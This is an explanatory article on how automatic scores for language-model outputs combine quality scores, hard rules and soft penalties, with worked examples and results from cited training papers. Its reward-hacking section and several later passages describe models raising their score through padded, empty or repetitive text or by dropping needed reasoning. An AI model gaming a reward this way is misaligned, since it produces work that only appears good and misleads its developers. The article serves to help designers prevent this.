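# Hard rules and soft penalties in the automatic scoring of generated text: how they are combined and how they fail

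## How generated text is scored, and what hard rules and soft penalties are

In automatic scoring, a computer program assigns a number to text written by a language model. The number stands in for a reader's judgement, which is slow and expensive to get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers per question, too many for people to read.

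A program that scores generated text often has three parts. The quality score estimates how good the text is. Hard rules are yes-or-no checks, and a text that fails any of them fails overall, whatever its quality. Soft penalties subtract more points as a fault gets worse, for instance as a text runs longer or uses more unwanted words. The program combines these parts into a single number, the combined score.

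### What the scores are for

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of automatic scoring. A language model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Papers in this field call the score a reward and the model being trained a policy, meaning something that produces texts with certain probabilities. The method suits tasks where the score comes late. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model often gets one score for a complete response and none for the individual words in it.

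*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two training methods that dominate current practice. For each prompt, the model writes a group of texts, and a program scores them all. Each text's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The algorithm makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. If four texts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

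A developer can also choose among a model's responses without changing the model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-N sampling as drawing N responses to a prompt, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected score but takes more computing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that N is usually between 4 and 64, and that answers chosen with N at 64 win comparisons 10–20% more often than answers generated by always taking the most probable next word.

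The same selection can produce training data. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers keep the answers that pass a check and train the model to imitate them. This method treats all correct answers alike and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, and it outperformed rejection sampling fine-tuning when DeepSeek's researchers compared the two on mathematics benchmarks. Scores can filter questions as well as answers. For *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, the developers sampled 16 solutions to every mathematics problem and dropped the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily. They then repeated the filtering with a stronger model, and 38,000 of the 501,000 problems remained.

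Benchmarks use the score to rank finished systems. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow exact instructions, has 25 types of constraint, each of which a short Python function can check. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded that most models overfit to those 25, and built a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new ones, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They compute both a strict accuracy and a loose one, which strips the opening or closing line and some font markup before checking. A text with a polite first sentence can therefore fail the strict check but pass the loose one. The researchers also used functions of this kind to compute rewards when training models and, for another training method, to pair an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one.

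### Where the quality score comes from

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on comparisons. Annotators, or a second language model, see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the network to score that response higher. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula relating scores to preferences. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. This matters when developers assign rejected texts a score of 0.

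A judging model is a general language model instructed to rate a text or pick the better of two. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) count the judge's ability to write out its reasons as an advantage, because most reward models return one opaque number. A judge that gives reasons can still be biased. Yang and colleagues list biases towards answers in a certain position and towards long answers, as well as poor reliability on complicated facts.

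The remaining source is a verifier, a program that checks whether a text meets a stated constraint or matches a known answer. Magistral's verifier for mathematics takes the last answer the model put in a marked box, converts it and the reference answer to a common form, and compares the two. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code against 20 tests, allowing four seconds for each. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) recommends verifiers wherever the task allows them, because they take little compute and return the same score every time. Verma adds that models can still exploit a checkable reward. For example, a program that checks a form field does not check the rest of the output.

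*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of checker matters. Each checker saw pairs of responses to an instruction and had to pick the one that followed it better. When the worse response broke a constraint on length, format or keywords, program code was right in 60.6% of cases and a judging model, QwQ-32B, in 31.5%. Language models count badly, so code is the better way to check a word limit. When the fault was in style or content, code was right in 13.2% of cases and the judge in 48.1%. Using code for the countable constraints and a judge for the others gave 58.1% overall, well above either alone.

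Peng and colleagues call countable constraints "hard" and others "soft", as is common in work on instruction following. In the design of scoring functions, the words instead describe how much a violation lowers the score. A 60-word limit is easy to check in either case. It is a hard rule if a 61-word text loses its whole score, and the basis of a soft penalty if the text loses a hundredth of a point.

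### Rules, penalties and gates

A hard rule is a yes-or-no check that rejects any text that fails it, whatever the text's quality. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring function made only of hard rules. A line of role-play dialogue must have the right format, its spoken part must have between 1 and 100 characters, and its similarity to the character's earlier lines must not exceed 0.4. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the line gets the lowest of the three results, so every line that passes all three checks scores 1, whether it is dull or brilliant.

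A rejected text receives a fixed score, called the rejection score. Magistral's developers set it at 0 for any answer in the wrong format and don't grade that answer further. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) sets it at −2 and scores accepted answers between 0 and 1, so a malformed answer always scores at least two points below a well-formed one.

A soft penalty is a deduction or a scaling factor that grows with the size of the violation. Magistral's length penalty is zero until a text comes within a set distance of the maximum length, then grows steadily to 0.1. The correct format earns 0.1, and a correct answer earns another 0.9. The full penalty therefore removes a tenth of a correct answer's score but all of a wrong answer's, leaving the wrong answer level with a malformed text unless it earns a separate 0.1 bonus for keeping to one language.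 The system with the −2 rejection score uses a scaling factor. A judging model rates the answer, and the system multiplies that rating by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the answer runs further past a target length.

The same constraint can be a hard rule or a soft penalty. A study of length control in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) compares a hard rule, which gives a reward of 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it, with a soft penalty, which makes a deduction proportional to the deviation. Under the hard rule, a text just over the limit and a text five times the limit both score 0.

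A gate is a condition that must hold before another part of the score counts. *ACE-SQL* (2026), a paper on turning plain-language questions into database queries, scores a query that returns the right result as 1 minus a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rises to 0.5 at 2,048. A wrong query scores 0 at any length. Without this gate, a short wrong answer would score higher than a long one, and a model could raise its score by stopping sooner.

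Gates can leave a model with nothing to learn from. Verma's example is a program that fills in web forms. If the points for correctly filled fields count only after a successful submission, a model that has never submitted anything scores nothing for its progress. Verma therefore keeps the penalties for unsafe actions, invalid actions and endless repetition outside the gate, so that they apply whether or not the task succeeds.

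### Why designers want both

A hard rule separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the texts within either group. *DLER* (2025), a study of length penalties, shows how this can hinder training. The researchers cut answers off at a fixed length and sampled 16 per prompt. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on about half of the prompts, mainly because every answer was too long. When all 16 scores are equal, none is above the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A penalty that grows with length would have separated the slightly long answers from the very long ones.

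Penalties alone are not enough, because a text of high enough quality can offset a penalty. Some violations, such as a notice being too long for its space, should rule out a text regardless of its quality. The KuaiRP report takes the minimum of its checks so that a high result on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

The penalty rate is also hard to set, though a hard limit holds whatever the rate is. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos by first listing the events in them. They warn that under a weak length penalty such a model lists far too many events, such as one per second, while a strong penalty makes it brief before it has learned to be accurate, so it leaves out events it needs.

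### Reward hacking

Every part of a combined score is a simpler substitute for something its designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task the score stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it with two functions: the true objective, which nobody can compute, and the proxy that training uses instead. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards texts that do well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Fu and colleagues give repetitive and overly wordy answers as typical results of reward hacking. A text that scores well but is empty, repetitive, padded or senseless is a degenerate output.

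Wang and colleagues trace the problem to compression. A score maps many different texts to the same number, and training can favor whichever of them is easiest to write. A word counter, for example, gives every 50-word text the same score. Selection without any training runs the same risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N in best-of-N sampling makes it easier to find a response that exploits the reward model's errors.

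Yang and colleagues argue that each extra component of a score gives the policy one more thing to exploit, so a simple right-or-wrong reward is harder to hack. That is a fair warning, but open-ended writing seldom has a right-or-wrong check that could be used instead.

### Six drafts of a notice

In an invented example, a language model has to write a notice for language learners in at most 60 words, and there is a list of permitted words. The model produces six drafts. Each draft gets a quality score between 0 and 1 for how well it works as a notice, regardless of the word limit and the list.

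The soft penalty is 0.01 for each word above 40 plus 0.05 for each word not on the list. The hard rule gives any text longer than 60 words a score of 0.

| Draft | Words | Off-list words | Quality | Soft penalty | Within 60 words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 | yes |
| B | 61 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.21 + 0 = 0.21 | no |
| C | 45 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 | yes |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | yes |
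| E | 120 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25 | no |
| F | 60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0 = 0.20 | yes |

Draft E is the best written and breaks both constraints badly. Draft B is nearly as good and uses only listed words, but is one word too long. Draft F is exactly 60 words long and repeats permitted words without making sense. Its penalty is slightly lower than that of Draft A, a usable notice with one unlisted word. Draft D has only five words and no penalty.

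## Ways to combine quality, rules and penalties in one score

A scoring program can add its parts, multiply them, use one part as a gate for another, or rank texts by compliance first and quality second. The method determines which of the six drafts wins and which faults a model can make up for by doing well elsewhere.

R is the quality score, and S is a second score that rises as a text complies better, for instance by being shorter. Adding them gives R + λS, where the weight λ sets how much compliance counts. Subtracting a soft penalty P has the same form, R − λP. Multiplying gives R × S, with S between 0 and 1. In a gated score, S counts only if R passes some test. The drafts are gated on the hard rule instead, so quality and penalty count only if the text stays within 60 words.

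The table scores the drafts in each way. The rejection score is 0, and the multiplied version uses quality × max(0, 1 − penalty).

| Draft | Subtraction, no rule | Rule, then subtraction | Rule, then multiplication | Place by compliance, then quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (58 words, one unlisted) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.616 | 1 |
| B (61 words) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C (45 words) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 2 |
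| D (5 words) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |
| E (120 words, nine unlisted) | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| F (60 words, senseless) | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 4 |

### Adding and compensation

With subtraction alone, Draft B wins, although it is too long for its space. Its 61st word lowers the score by 0.01, the same as its 60th, and its higher quality more than offsets both deductions. A gain on one part of the score makes up for a loss on another, which is called compensation. Under addition, one text beats another whenever its lead in R is larger than λ times its deficit in S, regardless of how good either text is in absolute terms.

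Sometimes a designer wants this. Drafts A and C score nearly the same, which is reasonable for a fuller notice and a plainer one. But the ranking can go wrong if the weights are off. If the designer multiplies all penalties by w, Draft A scores 0.80 − 0.23w and Draft C scores 0.60 − 0.05w, so C ranks above A once w passes 1.11. Draft D, which is only five words long, has no penalty and scores 0.10 whatever w is. At w = 3.05, Draft A scores 0.0985, which is lower than Draft D.

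A training algorithm will make such trades if they raise the reward. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent one in a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers compared the lengths of the correct answers in each group and shifted the penalties so that they averaged zero. The group's total reward could then rise only through better accuracy. The penalty on its own could still push the model towards shorter reasoning and lower accuracy, probably because the algorithm compares texts within a group, where a short correct answer still scored higher than a long one.

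### Gates and the rejection score

Adding the 60-word rule keeps B and E from winning but creates a new fault. The scores are now A 0.57, C 0.55, D 0.10, B and E 0, and F −0.15. Draft F obeys the limit but makes no sense, and it scores below B and E, which the rule rejected. A model that had produced only B and F would learn from these scores to break the limit.

The inversion happens because the rejection score is 0, while a passing text can score below 0. To prevent it for every possible text, the rejection score must be below the lowest score a passing text can get, which is the lowest possible quality minus the largest possible penalty. In the example, the lowest possible quality is 0. A passing text has at most 60 words, so its length penalty is at most 0.20, and if all 60 words are off the list, they add a penalty of 3.00. The lowest passing score is therefore −3.20, so the rejection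 score must be below that.

If −3.20 seems extreme, the designer can cap the penalty. With a cap of 0.5, no passing text scores below −0.5 and a rejection score of −1 is low enough. With no upper bound on the penalty, no rejection score is safe. (How far below matters too when training compares texts within a group.)

The same inversion can occur in a common formula for training reasoning models. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the score as 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct answer longer than 1/γ scores less than a wrong one. With γ at 0.0001, for example, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2. Developers keep γ small so that length doesn't dominate the score, but the paper reports that naively mixing the correctness and length rewards often lowers performance anyway. *ACE-SQL* avoids the inversion by capping its length penalty at 0.5.

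A designer may also want some failures to rank below others. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to an answer that exceeds the maximum length, which ranks it below a wrong answer within the limit. The finer length term applies only to correct answers.

### Multiplying

Multiplication puts the drafts in a more sensible order: A 0.616, C 0.57, D 0.10, F 0.04, and 0 for the rejected B and E. The penalty can lower a passing text's score, but not below zero. A passing text can still tie with a rejected one if its penalty is exactly 1, as it is for a 60-word notice with 16 unlisted words, so a rejection score slightly below zero is still safer.

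Multiplication makes compensation harder but still possible. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two quality scores, whereas under subtraction it depended on their difference. Draft D has an eighth of Draft A's quality, so D wins only when A's factor falls below an eighth. That happens at about 3.8 times the original penalties, compared with 3.05 under subtraction. If the factor had a floor of 0.3, Draft A would score at least 0.24 and D could not catch it at any penalty weight.

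Multiplying a quality score by a penalty factor works only if the quality score is not negative. If a reward model gives a text −2 and the length factor is 0.5, the product is −1, so the penalty raises the score. Raw scores from a reward model therefore need converting to a positive scale first.

An early example of the multiplied form comes from text simplification. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to rewrite news paragraphs in easier English. They scored each rewrite between 0 and 1 for simplicity, fluency and how much of the original content it kept, and multiplied the three scores together. They then multiplied the result by two hard rules, which they called guardrails. Each rule returned 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure reduced the whole score to zero. The first rule required the rewrite to be between 0.6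 and 1.5 times as long as the original. The second failed any rewrite that named a person, place or organisation missing from the original.

The researchers set the length range so that 98% of a collection of human-written simplifications would pass. The rule on names was cruder. It would reject a text that replaced La Paz with Bolivia, a change a human editor might well make. The researchers accepted this loss because new names in machine-written text were mostly errors.

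The trained model did well for its time. In a reading test with 244 usable submissions, people took an average of 143 seconds to answer comprehension questions with its simplified texts and 174 seconds with the originals. Part of the gain came from the simplified texts being shorter. Adjusted for length, the speed-up was 6%, compared with 15% for simplifications by professional editors.

They also retrained the model with one component missing at a time. Without the fluency score, the model wrote fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated." Yet its output scored higher than the full model's on SARI, a standard measure of simplification (0.718 to 0.709), and had a lower reading level than the original text in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the full model. A product penalizes a flaw only if one of its components measures it. The study didn't compare multiplying the components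 with adding them, so it is better evidence for the choice of components than for multiplying them.

Multiplying many factors also lowers the score of ordinary good work. Simplifications written by people averaged about 0.9 on one of Laban and colleagues' fluency measures and 0.76 on content. A text with exactly those values would score 0.68 before the other factors apply.

Large scoring functions often mix the forms. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns images of document pages into text. Its reward is a weighted sum of 34 components, 12 of which are penalties. A length factor multiplies seven of the content scores, so a badly overlong or repetitive transcription loses credit for what it got right. The factor does not multiply the penalties, which is a sound choice because a factor below 1 would shrink the penalties on an overlong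 text.

For transcriptions that are too short, they use only the factor, because they found that a direct penalty for shortness can rank an empty page above a half-finished one. Similarly, a penalty for leaving a table unclosed lowers the score more for starting a table and running out of space than for omitting it, so their version also checks for missing rows. Both penalties had seemed reasonable when considered alone.

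### Adding against multiplying in training

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared the two forms directly. Their subject was length inflation, the tendency of models to write more and more as reinforcement learning goes on. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), scores a response as

R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the average length of the responses to the same prompt, and α sets the strength. For mathematics they set α to 0.33. A response of average length then keeps 75% of its quality score, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Since even the shortest response can keep no more than 100%, it can overtake a response of average length only if it has at least three quarters of its quality.

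Two propositions explain why the forms behave differently under GRPO. Write μ for a mean within the group. For the added form, the distance of a text's score from the group mean is

(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

and the advantage is this distance divided by the group's standard deviation. The length term, S − μ_S, enters with the fixed weight λ, however good or bad the text is. Suppose that every answer to a hard question is wrong, so that R is 0 throughout. Only the length term remains, and the division by the standard deviation cancels λ. The shortest wrong answer gets the same large positive advantage whether λ is 1 or 0.001, which suggests why a smaller weight doesn't cure the problem.

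For the multiplied form, the distance from the mean is

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS

where σ_RS, the covariance of R and S within the group, is the same for every text. The length term now carries the text's own quality as its weight. If two responses are both 0.2 above the group's average on S, the one with quality 0.9 gains 0.18 from it and the one with quality 0.1 gains 0.02. A wrong answer with R at 0 gains nothing by being short. When all the answers are wrong, all the scores are 0 and the group teaches the model nothing about length.

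The experimental results matched the algebra. At every λ that Li and colleagues tried, training with the added form quickly shortened the responses and the task reward fell, while with the multiplied form the task reward kept improving. This comparison isolates the effect of the formula better than any of their other results.

GR3 was also compared with complete methods from other research teams, after 800 training steps each. Truncation sets a fixed length limit, and even a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds that limit. Arora and Zanette's gated penalty lowers a correct answer's score more the longer the answer is relative to others in its group. AIME24 is a set of hard competition problems, and MATH500 is easier.

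| Method | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
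| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Truncation lowered accuracy on the hard problems, where the model needed the space, while the gated penalty lowered it on the easy ones. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on easy problems to how the penalty measures length, as the distance from the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers to an easy question are all about equally long, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens count as a huge excess. The model responded by leaving out steps that it needed. This is a fault in the length measure and only weak evidence against gates in general. Li and colleagues left another group-relative method, from the model Kimi k1.5, out of the table because training with it collapsed, which they attribute to adding the length term without a gate.

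In longer runs with a model of 7 billion parameters, GR3 scored 60.1 on AIME24 with 7,923 tokens per answer, while plain GRPO scored 57.1 with 11,079. On one programming benchmark, the same model wrote about 30% fewer tokens with GR3 and scored only slightly lower, 41.6 compared with 42.4 without it. For chat, where a reward model supplied R, GR3 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of open-ended answers, from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average length barely changed, from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Plain GRPO raised the score to 90.6 and doubled the length. To keep R positive, the researchers subtracted the reward model's score for a reference answer and applied an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 to the difference.

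The strength of the penalty, α, still matters when the penalty is multiplied by the quality score. With α at 1.0, a smaller model scored 34.9 on AIME24, below the 39.6 of plain GRPO, but with α at 0.33 it scored 45.2. For chat, α was 0.00133, so a response of average length lost about a thousandth of its quality score. Li and colleagues chose these values with a short calibration run, checking that a top-scoring response of average length seldom fell below its group's mean.

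### Gates on a graded quality score

If R is either 0 or 1, multiplying and gated subtraction give the same result: a wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus its penalty. Li and colleagues' objection to gates concerns graded scores, such as those from a reward model. There the gate needs a threshold, and the penalty applies as soon as a text passes it. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.2, a text of quality 0.59 scores 0.59, while one of quality 0.61 scores 0.41.

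They tested this by turning GR3's length factor into a penalty that applied only above a threshold and training chat models with several thresholds. All of these models got less task reward than one trained with plain GRPO, and their answers became shorter than before training.

A later experiment, reported in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026), had a better result. The team trained a model to write out some reasoning and then predict a shopper's next search. Its graded quality score combined agreement with the real search, support in the shopper's behavior and a judging model's ratings. The team trained the same starting model with different rewards and compared the results at the same point in training.

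| Reward | Quality (%) | Hard failures (%) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5 | 8.5 | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2 | 3.6 | 62 |
| Subtraction, no gate | 64.8 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Subtraction above a fixed budget, with a quality gate | 74.0 | 3.0 | 42 |
| Full design, with multiplication | 78.6 | 1.6 | 14 |

Ungated subtraction looked good at first, with quality at 72.8% and only six tokens of reasoning. Then the model stopped reasoning and ended up worse than it had started. A judge that looked mainly at wording would still have approved its searches, which scored 0.806 for expression, higher than under the quality-only reward. But their score for being grounded in the shopper's behavior fell from 0.762 to 0.388.

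Adding a threshold gate and a budget brought quality back above the quality-only level. This gate probably worked partly because the penalty covered only the reasoning beyond the budget. A text that crossed the threshold within its budget lost nothing, so the sudden drop that Li and colleagues describe affected only texts that went over budget. Their test therefore counts against a penalty that starts at full strength at the threshold, but it doesn't rule out threshold gates in general.

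The full design did best, but this doesn't show that multiplying caused the improvement. Between the gated version and the final one, the team also gave each prompt its own budget, made the penalty's strength adjust automatically, and added a check against reversing clear differences in quality. The last step, which introduced both multiplication and the check, raised quality from 75.7% to 78.6%.

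### Ranking by compliance first

In the strictest form, every text that obeys the rules ranks above every text that breaks one, and quality determines the order within each group. A program can express this as a single number by adding a constant, larger than the range of quality scores, to the score of each text that passes. With quality between 0 and 1 and a constant of 2, the drafts score A 2.80, C 2.60, D 2.10, F 2.05, E 0.95 and B 0.90.

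The drawback shows in the middle of that list, where Draft F, which is nonsense, ranks well above Draft B, which is one word too long. This does no harm if a program only has to pick the best of several drafts and at least one good draft passes. If none does, the program returns nonsense. Ordering the rejected drafts by quality is also questionable, since it places the 120-word Draft E above the 61-word Draft B. Someone who plans to repair a rejected draft would rather order them by the size of the violation.

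The shopping model's final reward is a milder version with three levels. An output that fails a hard check, for example because it is empty or contains several searches, scores −1. An output that passes but falls below the quality threshold scores its quality, between 0 and 1. One that also meets the threshold scores its quality times a length factor, but never less than a fixed floor. If the floor is at least as high as the threshold, extra reasoning can't drop an output that meets the threshold below one that misses it. In the earlier example, the text of quality 0.61 would score 0.60 instead of 0.41.

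A floor on the score has its own drawback, because all texts at the floor score the same and the training algorithm can't distinguish between them. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* lists this saturation among the things to monitor.

### When a fixed deduction amounts to a hard rule

A program can also keep the score of a text that breaks a rule and subtract a fixed amount C from it. With C at 0.1, Draft B scores 0.59 and still beats Draft A, so a text can break the rule and outrank one that passes. With C at 1, B scores −0.31 and E −1.30, and both fall below all four drafts that pass. When the program is choosing among finished texts, the deduction works as a hard rule once C exceeds the largest lead that a rule-breaking text can have over a passing one.

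Training is different, because the result is a set of probabilities. Developers often hold the policy close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. They do so by subtracting β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A large β holds the policy tightly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out what the best possible policy then looks like:

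π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the reference model's probability of generating text x, r(x) is the text's combined score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Compared with the reference model, the policy shifts probability towards texts with high scores.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The aim is to maximize the average score minus β times the divergence, while the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any text's probability must bring no gain, which means that

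r(x) − β(log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

for every text, where λ is now the constant that enforces the sum. Rearranging gives log π(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant, and taking the exponential gives the formula.

Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves the ratio of their reference probabilities times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). A deduction of C for breaking a rule therefore multiplies a text's odds, relative to a text that obeys the rule, by exp(−C/β).

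Suppose the deduction C is 1 and that, without it, the best policy would break the rule in 20% of its texts. When β is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the best policy breaks the rule in about one text in 88,000. The deduction is then a hard rule for most purposes. When β is 0.5, the multiplier is exp(−2), or about 1 in 7.4, and the rate falls only to 3.3%, so the same deduction is plainly a soft penalty.

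A designer can also use the formula to find the deduction needed. To cut the odds a thousandfold, C has to be β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β, which is 0.69 when β is 0.1 and 3.45 when β is 0.5. If breaking the rule can also raise quality, the deduction has to cover that gain as well. A full point of quality gained by breaking the rule cancels a deduction of 1, whatever β is.

Practitioners often set β very low. Rangapur and colleagues used 0.04 for their document model, and Li and colleagues used 0.001 for chat and 0 for mathematics and programming. Under the formula, a deduction of 0.01 when β is 0.001 has the same effect as a deduction of 1 when β is 0.1. When β is 0, nothing keeps the policy close to the reference model, and the optimal policy never produces a text that would have tied for the best score without a deduction, however small the deduction is.

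These statements describe the best possible policy, and training may stop far from it. If a model never writes a text that obeys the rule, it has no such text to learn from. GRPO also divides the scores by each group's standard deviation, so the same β doesn't constrain the policy equally on every prompt.

An absolute ban is the limiting case, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The ideal policy gives every text with a curse zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the same kind of filtered distribution as β approaches 0. In a toy case with five possible texts, the reference model gives the three valid ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. In the limit, the invalid texts have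 zero probability and the valid ones are rescaled to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

Dymetman doubts that real training reaches the filtered distribution, because a real model can usually only approximate it. In the toy case, one approximate policy stays close to the filtered distribution and is valid 93% of the time. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single text. Dymetman's formula favors the repetitive policy once β falls below about 0.06. Lowering β to make a rule stricter can therefore produce a model that obeys the rule by writing the same text most of the time.

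## Length limits and length penalties

Designers limit length for different reasons. A notice has to fit its space, while every token of a reasoning model's answer takes computing time. Some limits must also keep text from being too short. Penalties therefore have very different shapes, and a shape that suits one purpose can do harm when used for another.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, fitted many of these shapes into one formula:

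score = C(y) + λ(y) × S(y)

C is the reward for correctness, S depends on the length of the text y, and λ determines which texts the length term applies to. If λ is 1 for every text, the formula simply adds S to C. If λ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, correctness is a gate for the length term.

### Cutting answers off at a maximum

The simplest limit is a maximum number of tokens, at which the model stops writing. Because the final answer usually comes last, the verifier finds none in a response that was cut off and marks it wrong. In the shared formula, C is then 0 and the score depends only on S, which equals the usual correctness reward up to the limit and a fixed failing score beyond it. Liu and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a correct response of 8,190 tokens scores 1, and one that would have needed 8,200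 scores −0.5.

They used this rule to shorten the answers of a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages in the table cover four mathematics benchmarks, including the two shown.

| Limit during training | Average accuracy (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.9 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 10,177 |
| 8,192 tokens | 55.3 | 24.8 | 81.8 | 2,915 |
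| 6,144 tokens | 52.3 | 20.2 | 80.9 | 2,009 |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.4 | 19.2 | 77.7 | 1,646 |

The loosest limit removed 71% of tokens and lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, a good tradeoff for such a crude rule. As in the truncation runs of Li and colleagues, accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, dropping 4.1 points on AIME. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH500.

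Liu and colleagues then used a bonus instead of a tight cutoff to encourage short answers. In their method, LASER, a correct answer scores 1 at any length up to a cutoff of 16,384 tokens, and gets another 0.5 if it stays within a target, such as 4,096. A long correct answer therefore still scores well above a wrong one, unlike under truncation. A later version groups questions as easy, medium or hard by how many of the sampled answers are correct, sets a separate target for each group, and readjusts the targets during training. With it, the small model gained 6.1 points on AIME and used 63% fewer tokens than the original model.

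### DAPO's ramp

Even developers who want long answers need a maximum length, because generation has to stop somewhere. *DAPO*, published in March 2025 by researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, examined how to handle answers that reach this limit, which were usually penalized as if they were wrong.

Marking a response wrong because it was cut off at the length limit adds noise to training. DAPO's verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose two responses contain the same sound reasoning, but one finishes just inside the limit and the other is cut off. The first scores 1 and the second scores −1, so the training algorithm makes every step of the second response less likely, including the sound ones.

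The researchers first tried masking, which means leaving truncated responses out of the update so that they neither raise nor lower any probability. With Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, masking raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36% and made training more stable. However, a masked response also gives the model no reason to write less. They therefore added a ramp, a stretch of lengths over which the penalty grows steadily:

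- S = 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- S = (16,384 − length) / 4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens
- S = −1 beyond 20,480 tokens

The penalty applies to correct and wrong answers alike. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway up the ramp, scores 0.5, and one of exactly 20,480 tokens scores 0. Wrong answers of the same lengths score −1.5 and −2. Each additional token on the ramp lowers the score by about 0.00024, so a slight overrun has little effect. Correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, since the lowest score for a correct answer is 0 and the highest for a wrong one is −1.

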